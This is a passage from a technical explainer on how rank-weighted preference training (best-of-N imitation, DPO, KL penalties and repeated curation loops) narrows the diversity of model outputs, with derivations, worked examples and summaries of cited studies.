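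They also compared several objectives on the same base model, SDXL. This is the nearest thing in this literature to a direct comparison of winner-only imitation with ranked losses. The scores measure how well the images follow long prompts:

| Training objective | Prompt-following score |
|---|---|
| None (SDXL as released) | 74.65 |
| Fine-tuning on winning images only | 76.56 |
| Fine-tuning on all images, weighted by reward | 77.02 |
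| DPO on pairs | 78.84 |
| DPO with gain weights | 79.15 |
| RankDPO (gain and discount) | 79.26 |

Adding rejected images brought most of the improvement over imitation. The full lambda weight added 0.42 points to plain DPO, but only 0.11 came from the discount, the part that makes the weighting depend on rank. DPO with randomly assigned preferences scored 75.66, so about a point of the improvement over the released model does not depend on the preferences. RankDPO and plain DPO tied at 0.81 on visual quality. Karthik and colleagues do not report in the main text how much the images for one prompt differ from one another.

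## What outputs do these weights make more likely?

The pushes on the four bear stories describe one small training step. For schemes that only imitate responses and never push any down, we can also calculate the probability distribution that a full round of training leads to. This distribution depends on surprisingly few things.

### The target of one round of imitation

Suppose the starting model writes many stories about the bear and the seal, a reward model ranks them, and the policy imitates each story with a weight that depends on its rank. Let u be a story's quantile, the share of the starting model's stories that score lower. The median story has u = 0.5, and the highest-scoring stories have u close to 1. The quantiles of new stories from the starting model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed.

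Let w(u) be the ranking weight, scaled so that it averages 1 over all quantiles. The loss is the average of −w(u) log π(y) over the starting model's stories y. A weight of 2 has the same effect as putting two copies of the story in the training data, so the policy with the lowest loss is the one that matches the reweighted data:

new probability = old probability × w(u).

The distance moved follows directly. The ratio of new to old probability in the KL divergence is w(u), and averaging its logarithm over the new distribution gives

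KL(new ‖ old) = ∫ w(u) log w(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The reward scores have dropped out. Two reward models with opposite tastes would move the policy the same distance, in different directions.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) develops this kind of quantile weighting for optimisation in general. The weighting's main advantage there is that rescaling the scores has no effect. *Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still uses the same weights and notes that tuning them can substantially affect performance.

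Developers usually rank short lists, not a great many responses. If each list has N responses and the one ranked r-th gets a share aᵣ of the weight, the shares correspond to

w(u) = Σ aᵣ × N × C(N−1, r−1) × u^(N−r) × (1−u)^(r−1).

For the shares 1, 0, 0 and 0, this gives 4u³. With batches of two, de Vries and colleagues' method produces the more even shares 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0, for which the formula simplifies to 2u. This is the same weight as for best-of-2, even though each list has four responses.

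The target assumes unlimited samples and a policy that can match any distribution, but training a real policy also changes the probability of similar stories that nobody ranked. The derivation doesn't cover DPO or Plackett-Luce, because they lower the probability of some responses. That would require negative weights, and multiplying a probability by a negative weight doesn't give a valid probability.

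### Best-of-N and top fractions

The best of N stories has a quantile below u only if all N of them do, and the chance of that is u^N. The slope of this function is the weight:

w(u) = N u^(N−1).

Its logarithm is log N + (N−1) log u, and under the new distribution log u averages −1/N. The distance is therefore

KL = log N − (N−1)/N,

which comes to 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16. The lower-scoring half of the old stories keeps a share of (1/2)^N, or 6% for N = 4 and 0.0015% for N = 16. Stories gain probability only if they were above the 63rd percentile for N = 4, or the 83rd for N = 16, and no story becomes more than N times as likely as before.

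The distance grows only logarithmically with N, while the share of the lower half shrinks exponentially. Measuring the divergence in the opposite order makes the loss of low-ranked stories easier to see. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a bound of N − 1 − log N for that direction, which is 1.6 nats for N = 4 but 12.2 for N = 16.

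A blunter option is to keep the top fraction p of the stories and imitate them equally. The weight is then 1/p above the cut-off and zero below it, and the distance is log(1/p). *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with best-of-N by win rate, the chance that a new response outscores one from the starting model. Best-of-N wins at most N/(N+1) of comparisons, and keeping the top fraction wins 1 − p/2. Matching the 80% win rate of best-of-4 means keeping the top 40%, which gives a distance of 0.92 nats, compared with 0.64 for best-of-4. But drawing stories until one passes the cut-off takes 2.5 attempts on average, while best-of-4 always takes four.

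The two methods also treat good stories differently. Keeping the top 40% does not change the relative odds of a story at the 95th percentile and one at the 65th, while best-of-4 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-ranked story by about three. A hard cut-off removes more of the old distribution but preserves the variety of what remains.

### When outputs are few or tied

Researchers long treated log N − (N−1)/N as the exact divergence of best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues used a model with two equally likely outputs to show that it is only an upper bound. If the two endings of the bear story each have a probability of 0.5 and the reward model prefers the one in which the seal comes along, best-of-N gives the other ending only when all N draws produce it, which has a probability of (1/2)^N. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats for N = 4 and 0.69 for N = 16, while the formula gives 0.64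 and 1.84. The true divergence cannot exceed log 2, but the formula grows without limit as N increases.

The formula fails because it treats every draw as having its own quantile. An output with a probability of 0.5 covers half the quantile range, so its weight is the average of w(u) over that half. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* uses the same averaging for ties. For best-of-4, the averages are 0.125 for the lower half and 1.875 for the upper half, so the two outputs' probabilities change from 0.5 each to 0.0625 and 0.9375. Averaging makes the weights more even, which reduces the change in the policy.

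Beirami and colleagues also bound the formula's error. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For N = 16 and stories that are each less likely than one in a million, that is under 0.0005 nats, so the formula is accurate enough for long creative texts. It is inaccurate for short factual answers. In selected examples with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, it was already far off when N was about 20 for prompts such as a request for the capital of France. Mroueh extends the upper bound to rewards that give different responses the same score, and shows that the bound is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

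A checker that marks mathematical solutions only as right or wrong leaves all the right ones tied. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it raises the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, which preserves the diversity among them. A reward model that gives each solution a slightly different score leaves no ties, so best-of-N favours some correct solutions over others based on differences that may be pure noise.

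### Training a policy to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers to return one. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-N distribution while generating only one answer. Google used a version of the method for several open models, including Gemma 1.1.

Training can fit the policy to the best-of-N distribution by minimizing the KL divergence in either direction. Minimizing the forward divergence, KL(best-of-N ‖ policy), amounts to reward-ranked fine-tuning on responses from the starting model. Minimizing the backward divergence, KL(policy ‖ best-of-N), uses reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses. Each response is rewarded according to the logarithm of its estimated quantile, with a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

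Both divergences are zero only when the policy matches best-of-N exactly, so in principle the direction matters only if the policy can't do so. Suppose half of the target consists of cheerful stories in which the seal comes along, the other half consists of sad stories in which it stays behind, and the policy can only choose the tone and the ending independently. The best policy in the forward direction chooses each at random, which covers both kinds of story but makes half of the output mismatched, such as cheerful stories about an abandoned seal. In the backward direction, any chance of a mismatched story makes the divergence infinite, so the best policy writes only one of the two kinds. Language models are far more flexible than this, but limited training can leave a milder version of the same problem.

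In the backward direction, a policy that keeps only one of two equally likely kinds of output incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats, as with the two endings of the bear story. This penalty is finite, unlike the one in the forward direction, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on image models, goes too far in arguing that a policy can collapse to a single kind of output without penalty, on the grounds that outputs it never produces contribute nothing to the divergence.

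Sessa and colleagues tested each direction alone and an equal mix of the two on news summarisation with N = 8. The mix brought the policy close to best-of-N by both measures. It reached about the same reward quantiles as the backward direction alone, while the forward direction alone reached lower ones. The plots for this experiment show divergence and reward, so they don't directly show how varied the summaries were.

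*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses only the backward direction. Its objective is the average log-probability of the policy's responses under best-of-N plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. The backward direction therefore explicitly rewards spread, and a policy that collapses has not reached the optimum. In the paper's experiment, a small GPT-2 model was trained to write positive film reviews, and reward was plotted against distance from the starting model. Half of the best trade-offs among the fine-tuned models came from the paper's method, and imitating best-of-N samples did poorly. Together with the BOND results, this suggests that forward imitation often yields somewhat less reward, whatever its effect on diversity.

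*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the forward direction as ideal for preventing collapse but intractable, because it requires samples from the target. This requirement is an obstacle for many targets, but not for best-of-N, where drawing N responses and keeping the highest-ranked one produces a sample.

The logarithm of the quantile also changes more among bad stories than among good ones. Moving a story from the 10th to the 20th percentile adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while moving one from the 80th to the 90th adds only 0.12. Sessa and colleagues conclude that best-of-N mainly teaches a model to avoid bad responses. Their practical algorithm goes further and penalises a new response only if it scores below both of two responses drawn from a slowly updated copy of the policy. But the conclusion weakens as N grows, because the weight includes the quantile raised to the power N − 1. With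 N = 16, a story at the 99th percentile gets about four times the weight of one at the 90th, although both are good.

### Steepness as a setting

Best-of-N can only be made steeper by increasing N, which also empties the lower half. Tripp, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Optimization in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models*, use a different curve, with a setting for its steepness. They wanted to find molecules with extreme chemical properties, and they repeatedly retrained a generative model on all the molecules scored so far. Each molecule's weight is

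w ∝ 1 / (kN + rank),

where N is now the size of the dataset and the best molecule has rank 0. A very large k weights all molecules equally, and k = 0 puts all the weight on the best one. Tripp and colleagues considered keeping only the top 10% but argued that a neural network trained on so little data may overfit, so they gave every molecule a positive weight. They based the weights on ranks because a single extreme score could otherwise dominate.

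A useful summary of steepness is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal, and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. The table compares several schemes for 1,000 ranked samples:

| Weighting | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the lower-scoring half | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.1 | 0.23 | 25% | 630 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 6% | 440 |
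| k = 0.01 | 0.78 | 15% | 210 |
| Top 40% only | 0.92 | 0% | 400 |
| k = 0.001 | 1.72 | 9% | 34 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 0.0015% | 120 |

The weightings in the last two rows are nearly the same distance from equal weighting but distribute the weight very differently. With k = 0.001, the single best sample gets 13% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under best-of-16, yet the lower half still gets 9%. A policy trained with k = 0.001 might repeat a few outputs often and still occasionally produce almost anything.

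Tripp and colleagues used k = 0.001 on a dataset of roughly 250,000 molecules, which gives an effective sample size of about 12,000. After 500 evaluations, the best molecule had a median score of 21.2 over five runs. The same weighting without retraining reached only 5.95, barely above the unweighted model's 5.65, so the weights helped little unless the model was retrained on newly discovered molecules. Smaller values of k generally gave better results. The 50th-best molecule also improved, which Tripp and colleagues take as a sign that the method finds many unique high-scoring molecules. However, unique molecules can still be very similar, and effective sample size doesn't detect this either, because it counts near-copies as separate samples.

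### Distance and diversity

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* points out that if the starting distribution is uniform, the KL divergence from it equals the loss of entropy. But entropy ignores how similar the outputs are. For example, if there are 1,000 equally likely bear stories, 100 for each of ten plots, and a round of training keeps the top 10%, the KL divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats, and the entropy falls by the same amount. If the scores are unrelated to plot, the surviving 100 stories still cover about ten plots, and the Vendi score stays near 10 when stories with the same plot count as identical. If the reward model scores one plot highest, the surviving stories may all share it, in which case the Vendi score falls to 1.

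When the starting distribution is not uniform, training can even increase diversity while moving the policy away. Suppose the seal comes along in 90% of the starting model's stories and stays behind in 10%, and the reward model prefers the rarer ending but is otherwise indifferent. The Vendi score here counts only endings:

| N | Share of the rarer ending | KL divergence (nats) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
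| 1 | 10% | 0 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.22 | 1.90 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 16 | 81% | 1.42 | 1.62 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 2.29 | 1.01 |

The distance keeps increasing down the table, but diversity rises and then falls. At N = 16, the policy is more than twice as far from the starting model as at N = 7, and it is still more diverse than the starting model.

For tasks with checkable answers, one can separate harmless changes in a model's outputs from harmful ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the divergence among correct answers alone, alongside the total probability of a correct answer. If a model starts out correct a quarter of the time and training removes only the errors, the ordinary divergence is log 4, or 1.39 nats, but the divergence among correct answers is zero. If training also leaves the model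 with only one of its correct solutions, both divergences are positive.

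## Why does favouring top-ranked responses reduce diversity?

Three causes together explain diversity collapse better than a policy's distance from its starting model alone, since a policy can move a long way without becoming less diverse. Rankings don't record how small a preference is, the people and models that produce the rankings consistently favour certain kinds of response, and repeated training compounds the effect.

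### Small margins count in full

Suppose the starting model writes two kinds of bear story equally often. In kind A the seal comes along, and in kind B it stays behind. A reward model scores every A story 0.01 points above every B story. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives an A story a 50.25% chance of being preferred to a B story, so the two kinds are practically tied.

Imitating the best of four responses has the same effect whether the better kind leads by a small margin or by ten points. As in the earlier example of two equally likely endings, one round raises kind A from 50% to 93.75%. In the second round, kind B comes first only if all four draws are of kind B. The probability of that is now 0.0625 to the fourth power, so kind A reaches 99.998%.

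If training instead imitates one of the four stories chosen at random, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of each story's score, it follows the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model. Kind A then rises only to about 50.2% in the first round and would need about 360 rounds to reach 93.75%. Using the score margins greatly slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

The example is extreme because every A outscores every B, whereas real stories of the same kind also differ in quality. If the scores within each kind follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages differ by 0.01, imitating the best of four raises kind A's share to only 50.3%, and ten rounds would raise it to only about 51%. Ranking quickly eliminates a kind of response only when the scorer's preference against it is large relative to the spread of scores within each kind.

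The preference must also be consistent. If the order of each list is random, each of the four stories is equally likely to come first, so the expected share of kind A stays at 50%. With 10,000 training stories, sampling error typically moves the share by only half a percentage point per round, in a random direction.

A reward model, however, tends to repeat its errors, because it normally gives a story the same score every time, whereas a person who compares the same two stories twice may change their mind. Suppose the model's errors favour kind A for half of all prompts and kind B for the other half. Across all prompts, the mix stays at 50:50, but for each prompt, one round of best-of-four makes one kind 15 times as common as the other. Per-input diversity collapses, and a measure that pools responses to different prompts might not detect it.

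### A preference for familiar text

If rankings favour the same kind of response across many prompts, training on them can narrow a model's outputs in the same direction across those prompts. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that human rankings do this because people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by the probability assigned to it by a base model, which is trained only to predict text.

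Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, and tested whether typicality, measured as average log-probability per token under a base model, predicted which response people had rated as more helpful. It did with both base models they tried. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of being rated more helpful by 1.42 to 1.47, which corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons. An analysis of all 28,283 pairs that adjusted statistically for correctness also found a positive effect.

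They also tested 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets with five base models. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the model. This is weaker evidence because these pairs were not matched for correctness, and correct answers may be both more probable and better. One of the four datasets contains judgements by GPT-4, so the preference for more probable responses is not confined to human raters.

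The result is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but even in the matched pairs, some of the effect may reflect a reasonable preference for clarity, or a preference for length. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and more helpful. Later tokens in a long text also tend to be easier to predict because more context precedes them, and the analysis doesn't adjust for length.

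Zhang and colleagues also derive how the tilt could sharpen a policy's distribution. They assume that raters' scores equal a response's true usefulness plus α times its log-probability under the reference model. For equally useful responses, the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty then satisfies

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β).

When α equals β, the exponent is 2, so a 60:40 split between two responses becomes 69:31. A smaller β makes the split more uneven.

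The measured values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of L tokens, the exponent that matches the measurement is 1 + α/(βL). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the original formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but the corrected one gives 1.29 for a 20-token joke and 1.01 for a 500-token story. The measurements therefore suggest that training sharpens the distribution over long texts much less than the original formula seems to imply. Even an exponent of 1.01 has some effect, though, since the probabilities of two long stories can differ by many orders of magnitude.

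Top-heavy weighting can make a mild preference much stronger. A rater who prefers kind A in 59% of comparisons still chooses kind B fairly often. A reward model that learns this preference scores kind A about 0.36 points higher. If the stories are otherwise equal, best-of-four then always puts kind A first when at least one of the four is of that kind.

### Length and shared tastes

Length can have the same effect. Judges tend to favour long answers, and seem to have done so in Tang and Feng's experiments. Training a policy on such a judge's scores will gradually remove short answers from its outputs. This reduces variety in length, though it need not reduce the number of plots or opinions.

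Tilts could also come from tastes that many models share. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended questions from real users, such as requests for ideas. They found that individual models repeat themselves and that different models give very similar answers. They also gathered 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each example, enough to distinguish an answer that everyone finds average from one that some people love and others dislike.

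Jiang and colleagues compared these judgements with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The scores matched human ratings less well for answers on which people's tastes differed, even though the answers were comparable in overall quality. These are the cases in which it matters most that a ranking doesn't favour one taste. However, poor agreement with people does not prove that the scorers share the same preferences. The similar answers from different models suggest a shared preference, but overlapping training data could also produce them.

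Using a different model as the judge may not solve the problem. Earlier studies found that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the possibility that they also favour outputs from models similar to themselves. Combining judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If six reward models make independent errors of the same size, averaging their scores reduces the typical error by 59%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces it by only 24%, and adding more judges could not raise that above 29%.

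### Repeated selection

Developers often repeat the cycle of sampling, ranking and training, drawing new responses from the latest policy each time. If the reward model stays fixed and training fits the selected responses perfectly, T rounds of best-of-N have the same result as one round of best-of-N^T. After one round, the chance that a response scores below quantile u of the starting model's rewards is u^N. The best of N such responses scores below u only if all of them do, with probability (u^N)^N, or u^(N²). Each further round multiplies the exponent by N.

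| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent to | KL divergence from the start (nats) | Share from the starting model's top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 4% |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 15% |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 3.17 | 47% |
| 4 | Best-of-256 | 4.55 | 92% |
| 5 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 99.997% |

A developer who never compares more than four stories at a time can therefore end up with the selection pressure of best-of-1,024. Real training will not follow the table exactly, because training also changes the probability of stories that nobody sampled. Compounding depends on sampling from the latest policy in each round. If every round sampled from the original model and trained a fresh copy of it, five rounds would have the same target as one.

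In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens in the long run when selection takes margins into account. Their motivating example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each prompt. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images. A model trained on such data learns to imitate images that users have already selected.

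In their model, the generator produces K candidates, and a user picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. Training on the picks gives

new probability of x = old probability of x × H(x),

H(x) = average of K exp(r(x)) / ( exp(r(x)) + Σ exp(r(xᵢ)) ),

where the sum covers the other K − 1 candidates and the average is over random draws of them. The fraction without the factor K is a probability, so H(x) is always below K. With four candidates, no image can become more than four times as likely in one round, however high its reward is. Small values of K therefore limit the change per round, as small values of N do in best-of-N.

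Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(r) / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The average can never exceed exp(r_max), so the increases must add up to a finite total. This is possible only if the variance shrinks to zero. In the long run, practically all outputs have the highest reward.

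However, they need not be identical. Two responses with the same reward have the same H in every round, so their relative odds never change. If the starting model gives some probability to the set of responses with the highest reward, the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to that set. For example, if a tenth of all bear stories tie for the top score, all of them remain possible, in their original proportions. As with ties under best-of-N, how much diversity remains depends on how finely the reward distinguishes between good responses.

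With a very large number of candidates, T rounds have the same target as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 1/T. Repeating the cycle is then equivalent to weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplanes and frogs. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that the image showed an airplane, the outputs collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. Another experiment rewarded the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. This shows how a reward can favour some kinds of output even when it isn't intended to.

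### When preferences change too

The survival of tied responses depends on preferences staying fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. If users like two kinds of story equally but the model writes one slightly more often, that kind gains a small lead in reward. It becomes more common, and tastes drift further towards it. Wei and colleagues prove that the process can then lock in on a single output, and that the choice of output depends on the starting point.

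In the experiment, simulated users at first wanted only airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users at first wanted only cats, cats came to dominate instead. These are strong initial preferences, so a fixed reward would probably have led to a similar collapse. Changing how fast tastes drifted did not remove the lock-in. The experiment illustrates compounding well, but it provides less evidence about whether a slight initial advantage would be enough to cause lock-in.

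### Disagreement between raters

So far, all the selection in each case has followed one preference at a time. Suppose instead that 55% of raters always prefer stories of kind A and 45% always prefer kind B, and that one randomly chosen rater picks the best of each list of four. If p is the current share of kind A, its share after the next round is

0.55 × (1 − (1 − p)⁴) + 0.45 × p⁴.

Kind A starts at 50%, rises to 54% in the first round and eventually settles at about 59%. Kind B survives because the raters who prefer it pick it whenever it appears in a list. When kind B is very rare, each round multiplies its share by about 4 × 0.45, or 1.8. More generally, a kind of response survives this version of best-of-N if more than 1/N of the raters prefer it.

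Pooling the raters' judgements removes this protection. A single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would give kind A a lead of about 0.2 points, and best-of-four selection would then raise kind A's share to 93.75% in one round. A developer can therefore recruit raters with very different tastes and still train a policy that serves only the majority.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, prove a more general result for two reward functions. For each selection, chance decides which reward applies, with probability q for the first and 1 − q for the second. The proof requires that each reward has its own separate group of top responses and that selection does not favour anything outside the two groups. Each reward must also score the other's favourites lower by a clear margin Δ. Leaving out a small tolerance, the size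 of the overlap in taste is

κ = exp(−Δ).

Both groups survive if each reward is used with a probability greater than the relevant κ. With equal use and a margin of 3, κ is 0.05, and in the long run each group keeps between 47% and 53% of the outputs. With a margin of 1, each group is guaranteed only to keep between 21% and 79%. With a margin of 0.5, κ is 0.61 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

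These figures are for a very large number of candidates and describe the balance between the groups. Within a group, responses keep their original proportions if both rewards are constant across the group. Otherwise, each group can still narrow to its highest-reward responses.

Falahati and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with several rewards, each of which favoured a different class. They report the entropy of the class proportions, and its exponential gives an effective number of classes:

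| Preferences used in selection | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of classes | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.03 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two, used 30:70 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 83.2 |
| Two, used 40:60 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 80.2 |
| Two, used 50:50 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three, used equally | 1.36 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Four, used equally | 1.67 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| Five, used equally | 1.69 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower values are better. The real images cover all ten classes evenly, so generating more of the classes lowers the FID by itself. A lower FID is therefore not independent evidence that the individual images got better.

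Even with a 30:70 split between the two preferences, the outputs collapsed almost as completely as with one preference. The theorem rules this out if κ is below 0.3, so either the two rewards overlapped more than that, or finite samples and imperfect training made the minority preference easier to lose than it is in theory.

The preferences also have to be different enough. On simulated data with two clusters, both clusters survived when they were far apart, but the model converged on a compromise between them when the distance fell below about 2 units. In a small text experiment, Falahati and colleagues trained GPT-2 with two target lengths. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the output lengths remained.

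Random disagreement among raters does not protect diversity. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) models raters who share one underlying reward but add random fluctuations to it. If the fluctuations follow the same distribution for every response, the process still converges to the responses with the highest shared reward. The noise slows the selection, but no group of raters consistently favours any other kind of response.

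Zhao, Fu and Pham also show that, without data from outside the loop, a slight change in the reward can abruptly change the end result. In the bear stories example, whichever kind has a lead of 0.01 in reward eventually takes over completely, but if the two are tied, both survive in their original proportions.

### Mixing in real data

Developers can also limit the drift by adding data that hasn't gone through the selection, such as human-made examples or samples from the starting model. If these make up a fixed share of each round's training data, no kind of response can fall below that share of its original frequency. For example, if half of the training data is always an equal mix of the two kinds of bear story, kind B can't fall below 25%. Under best-of-four, it settles at 25.2% instead of disappearing.

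Ferbach and colleagues derive a bound on the total drift. If λ is the ratio of selected data to untouched data, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), then in every round

KL(policy ‖ reference) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

With four candidates and 90% untouched data, λ is 1/9 and the divergence never exceeds 0.41 nats. The condition is demanding because untouched data must make up more than 75% of the total for four candidates and about 94% for sixteen. Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that the process converges to a single stable distribution above the same threshold. Its behaviour below the threshold is still an open question for a finite number of candidates.

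A smaller share of real data may be enough to preserve diversity in practice. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Ferbach and colleagues, real images made up two thirds of the training data. The class proportions stayed roughly even, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the outputs even though users preferred airplanes. When real images from all classes made up half of each batch, these four classes ended at 6% to 8%, all below the target. When real images made up only a third of each batch but the mix was chosen to protect the four classes, they ended at 8% to 11%. The chosen mix cost slightly more in total because Wei and colleagues assumed images of the protected classes were more expensive to collect.

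Keeping the data from earlier rounds is a weaker safeguard. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) compares replacing the old data in each round with adding new data to it. In small statistical simulations, biased selection reduced the share of the rarest group even when the old data stayed in the training set. When new data replaced the old, the rarest group disappeared in the runs with 100 and 300 samples. In another simulation, where extreme values were fairly common, keeping all the data preserved the typical spread of about 2.0 when there was no selection, but with selection the spread fell to about 0.24. One possible reason is that the original data's share shrinks as the dataset grows, whereas the bound by Ferbach and colleagues requires a constant share.

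## Does a penalty for moving away from the starting model protect diversity?

Mixing untouched data into each round keeps a policy near its starting point. RLHF and DPO use a KL penalty for the same purpose, and Rafailov and colleagues expected it to maintain diversity. Its effect on diversity depends mostly on its weight, β. At the values developers normally use, even the best possible policy can have very little diversity.

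### What the penalty guarantees

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. For the four bear stories with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it writes the first story every time. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this changes when responses tie for the top score. If a checker marks solutions only as right or wrong, a policy that always writes the same right solution earns as much reward as one that writes a hundred different right solutions, so nothing in the reward stops training from losing the other 99.

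With the penalty, there is exactly one best policy, the one from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the total to one. Dymetman credits Korbak and co-authors (2022) with a theorem that says more than this. For any policy π, the penalised reward equals

β × [ log Z − KL(π ‖ π*) ].

Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy, maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the divergence from π*. Training with a KL penalty therefore has a target distribution, π*, just as imitating best-of-N has one, and we can ask how diverse π* is.

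An exponential is never zero, so any response that the reference model can produce remains possible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse to a few outputs. The proof is sound, but a probability can be above zero and still be far too small to matter. If the reference model gives the four stories equal probability, the target takes the same form as the InfoNCA targets, with β in place of the temperature τ:

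| β | Score 1.0 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 | Vendi score if the stories have nothing in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 31% | 21% | 14% | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 | 1.0 |

At β = 0.1, the penalty works roughly as one would want, since both good stories remain and the bad one nearly disappears. At β = 0.01, the second-best story disappears too. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every score by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten.

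### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this target means when raters disagree. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the ending in which the seal comes along, and the reference model writes both endings equally often. A reward model that fits these choices under Bradley-Terry gives the first ending a lead of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 points. The target divides this lead by β before taking the exponential, so the odds between the endings are

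(0.8/0.2)^(1/β).

At β = 1, the policy's odds of writing the majority's ending are 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. At β = 0.1, they are 4 to the tenth power, or about a million to one, so the policy writes the other ending about 0.0001% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100.

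They extend the argument to choices that hardly matter to anyone, such as which of two synonyms to use, and conclude that the policy would nearly always pick the same one. Whether it does depends on β. If 51% of raters prefer one word, the target uses it 60% of the time at β = 0.1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.01. If raters are evenly split, the target uses both words equally often at any β.

Amplifying the majority can also be useful. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, raters disagree 37% of the time, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. If the minority votes are mistakes, a policy that ignores them is better, just as a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. The formula treats mistakes and real differences in taste the same way, since both enter the reward model as the same 80:20 split.

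Xiao and co-authors had already described the problem in 2024, calling it preference collapse: in extreme cases, minority preferences almost vanish from the policy. The reference model can distort the result, as can small values of β. If the reference model writes the majority's ending 90% of the time, the target assigns that ending a probability of 97% even at β = 1, although only 80% of raters prefer it. Xiao and co-authors propose rewarding the policy's entropy instead of its closeness to the reference model. With the right weight on entropy, the target is proportional to exp(r), which gives an 80:20 split regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Slocum and colleagues note that this earlier work did not include experiments on generating text.

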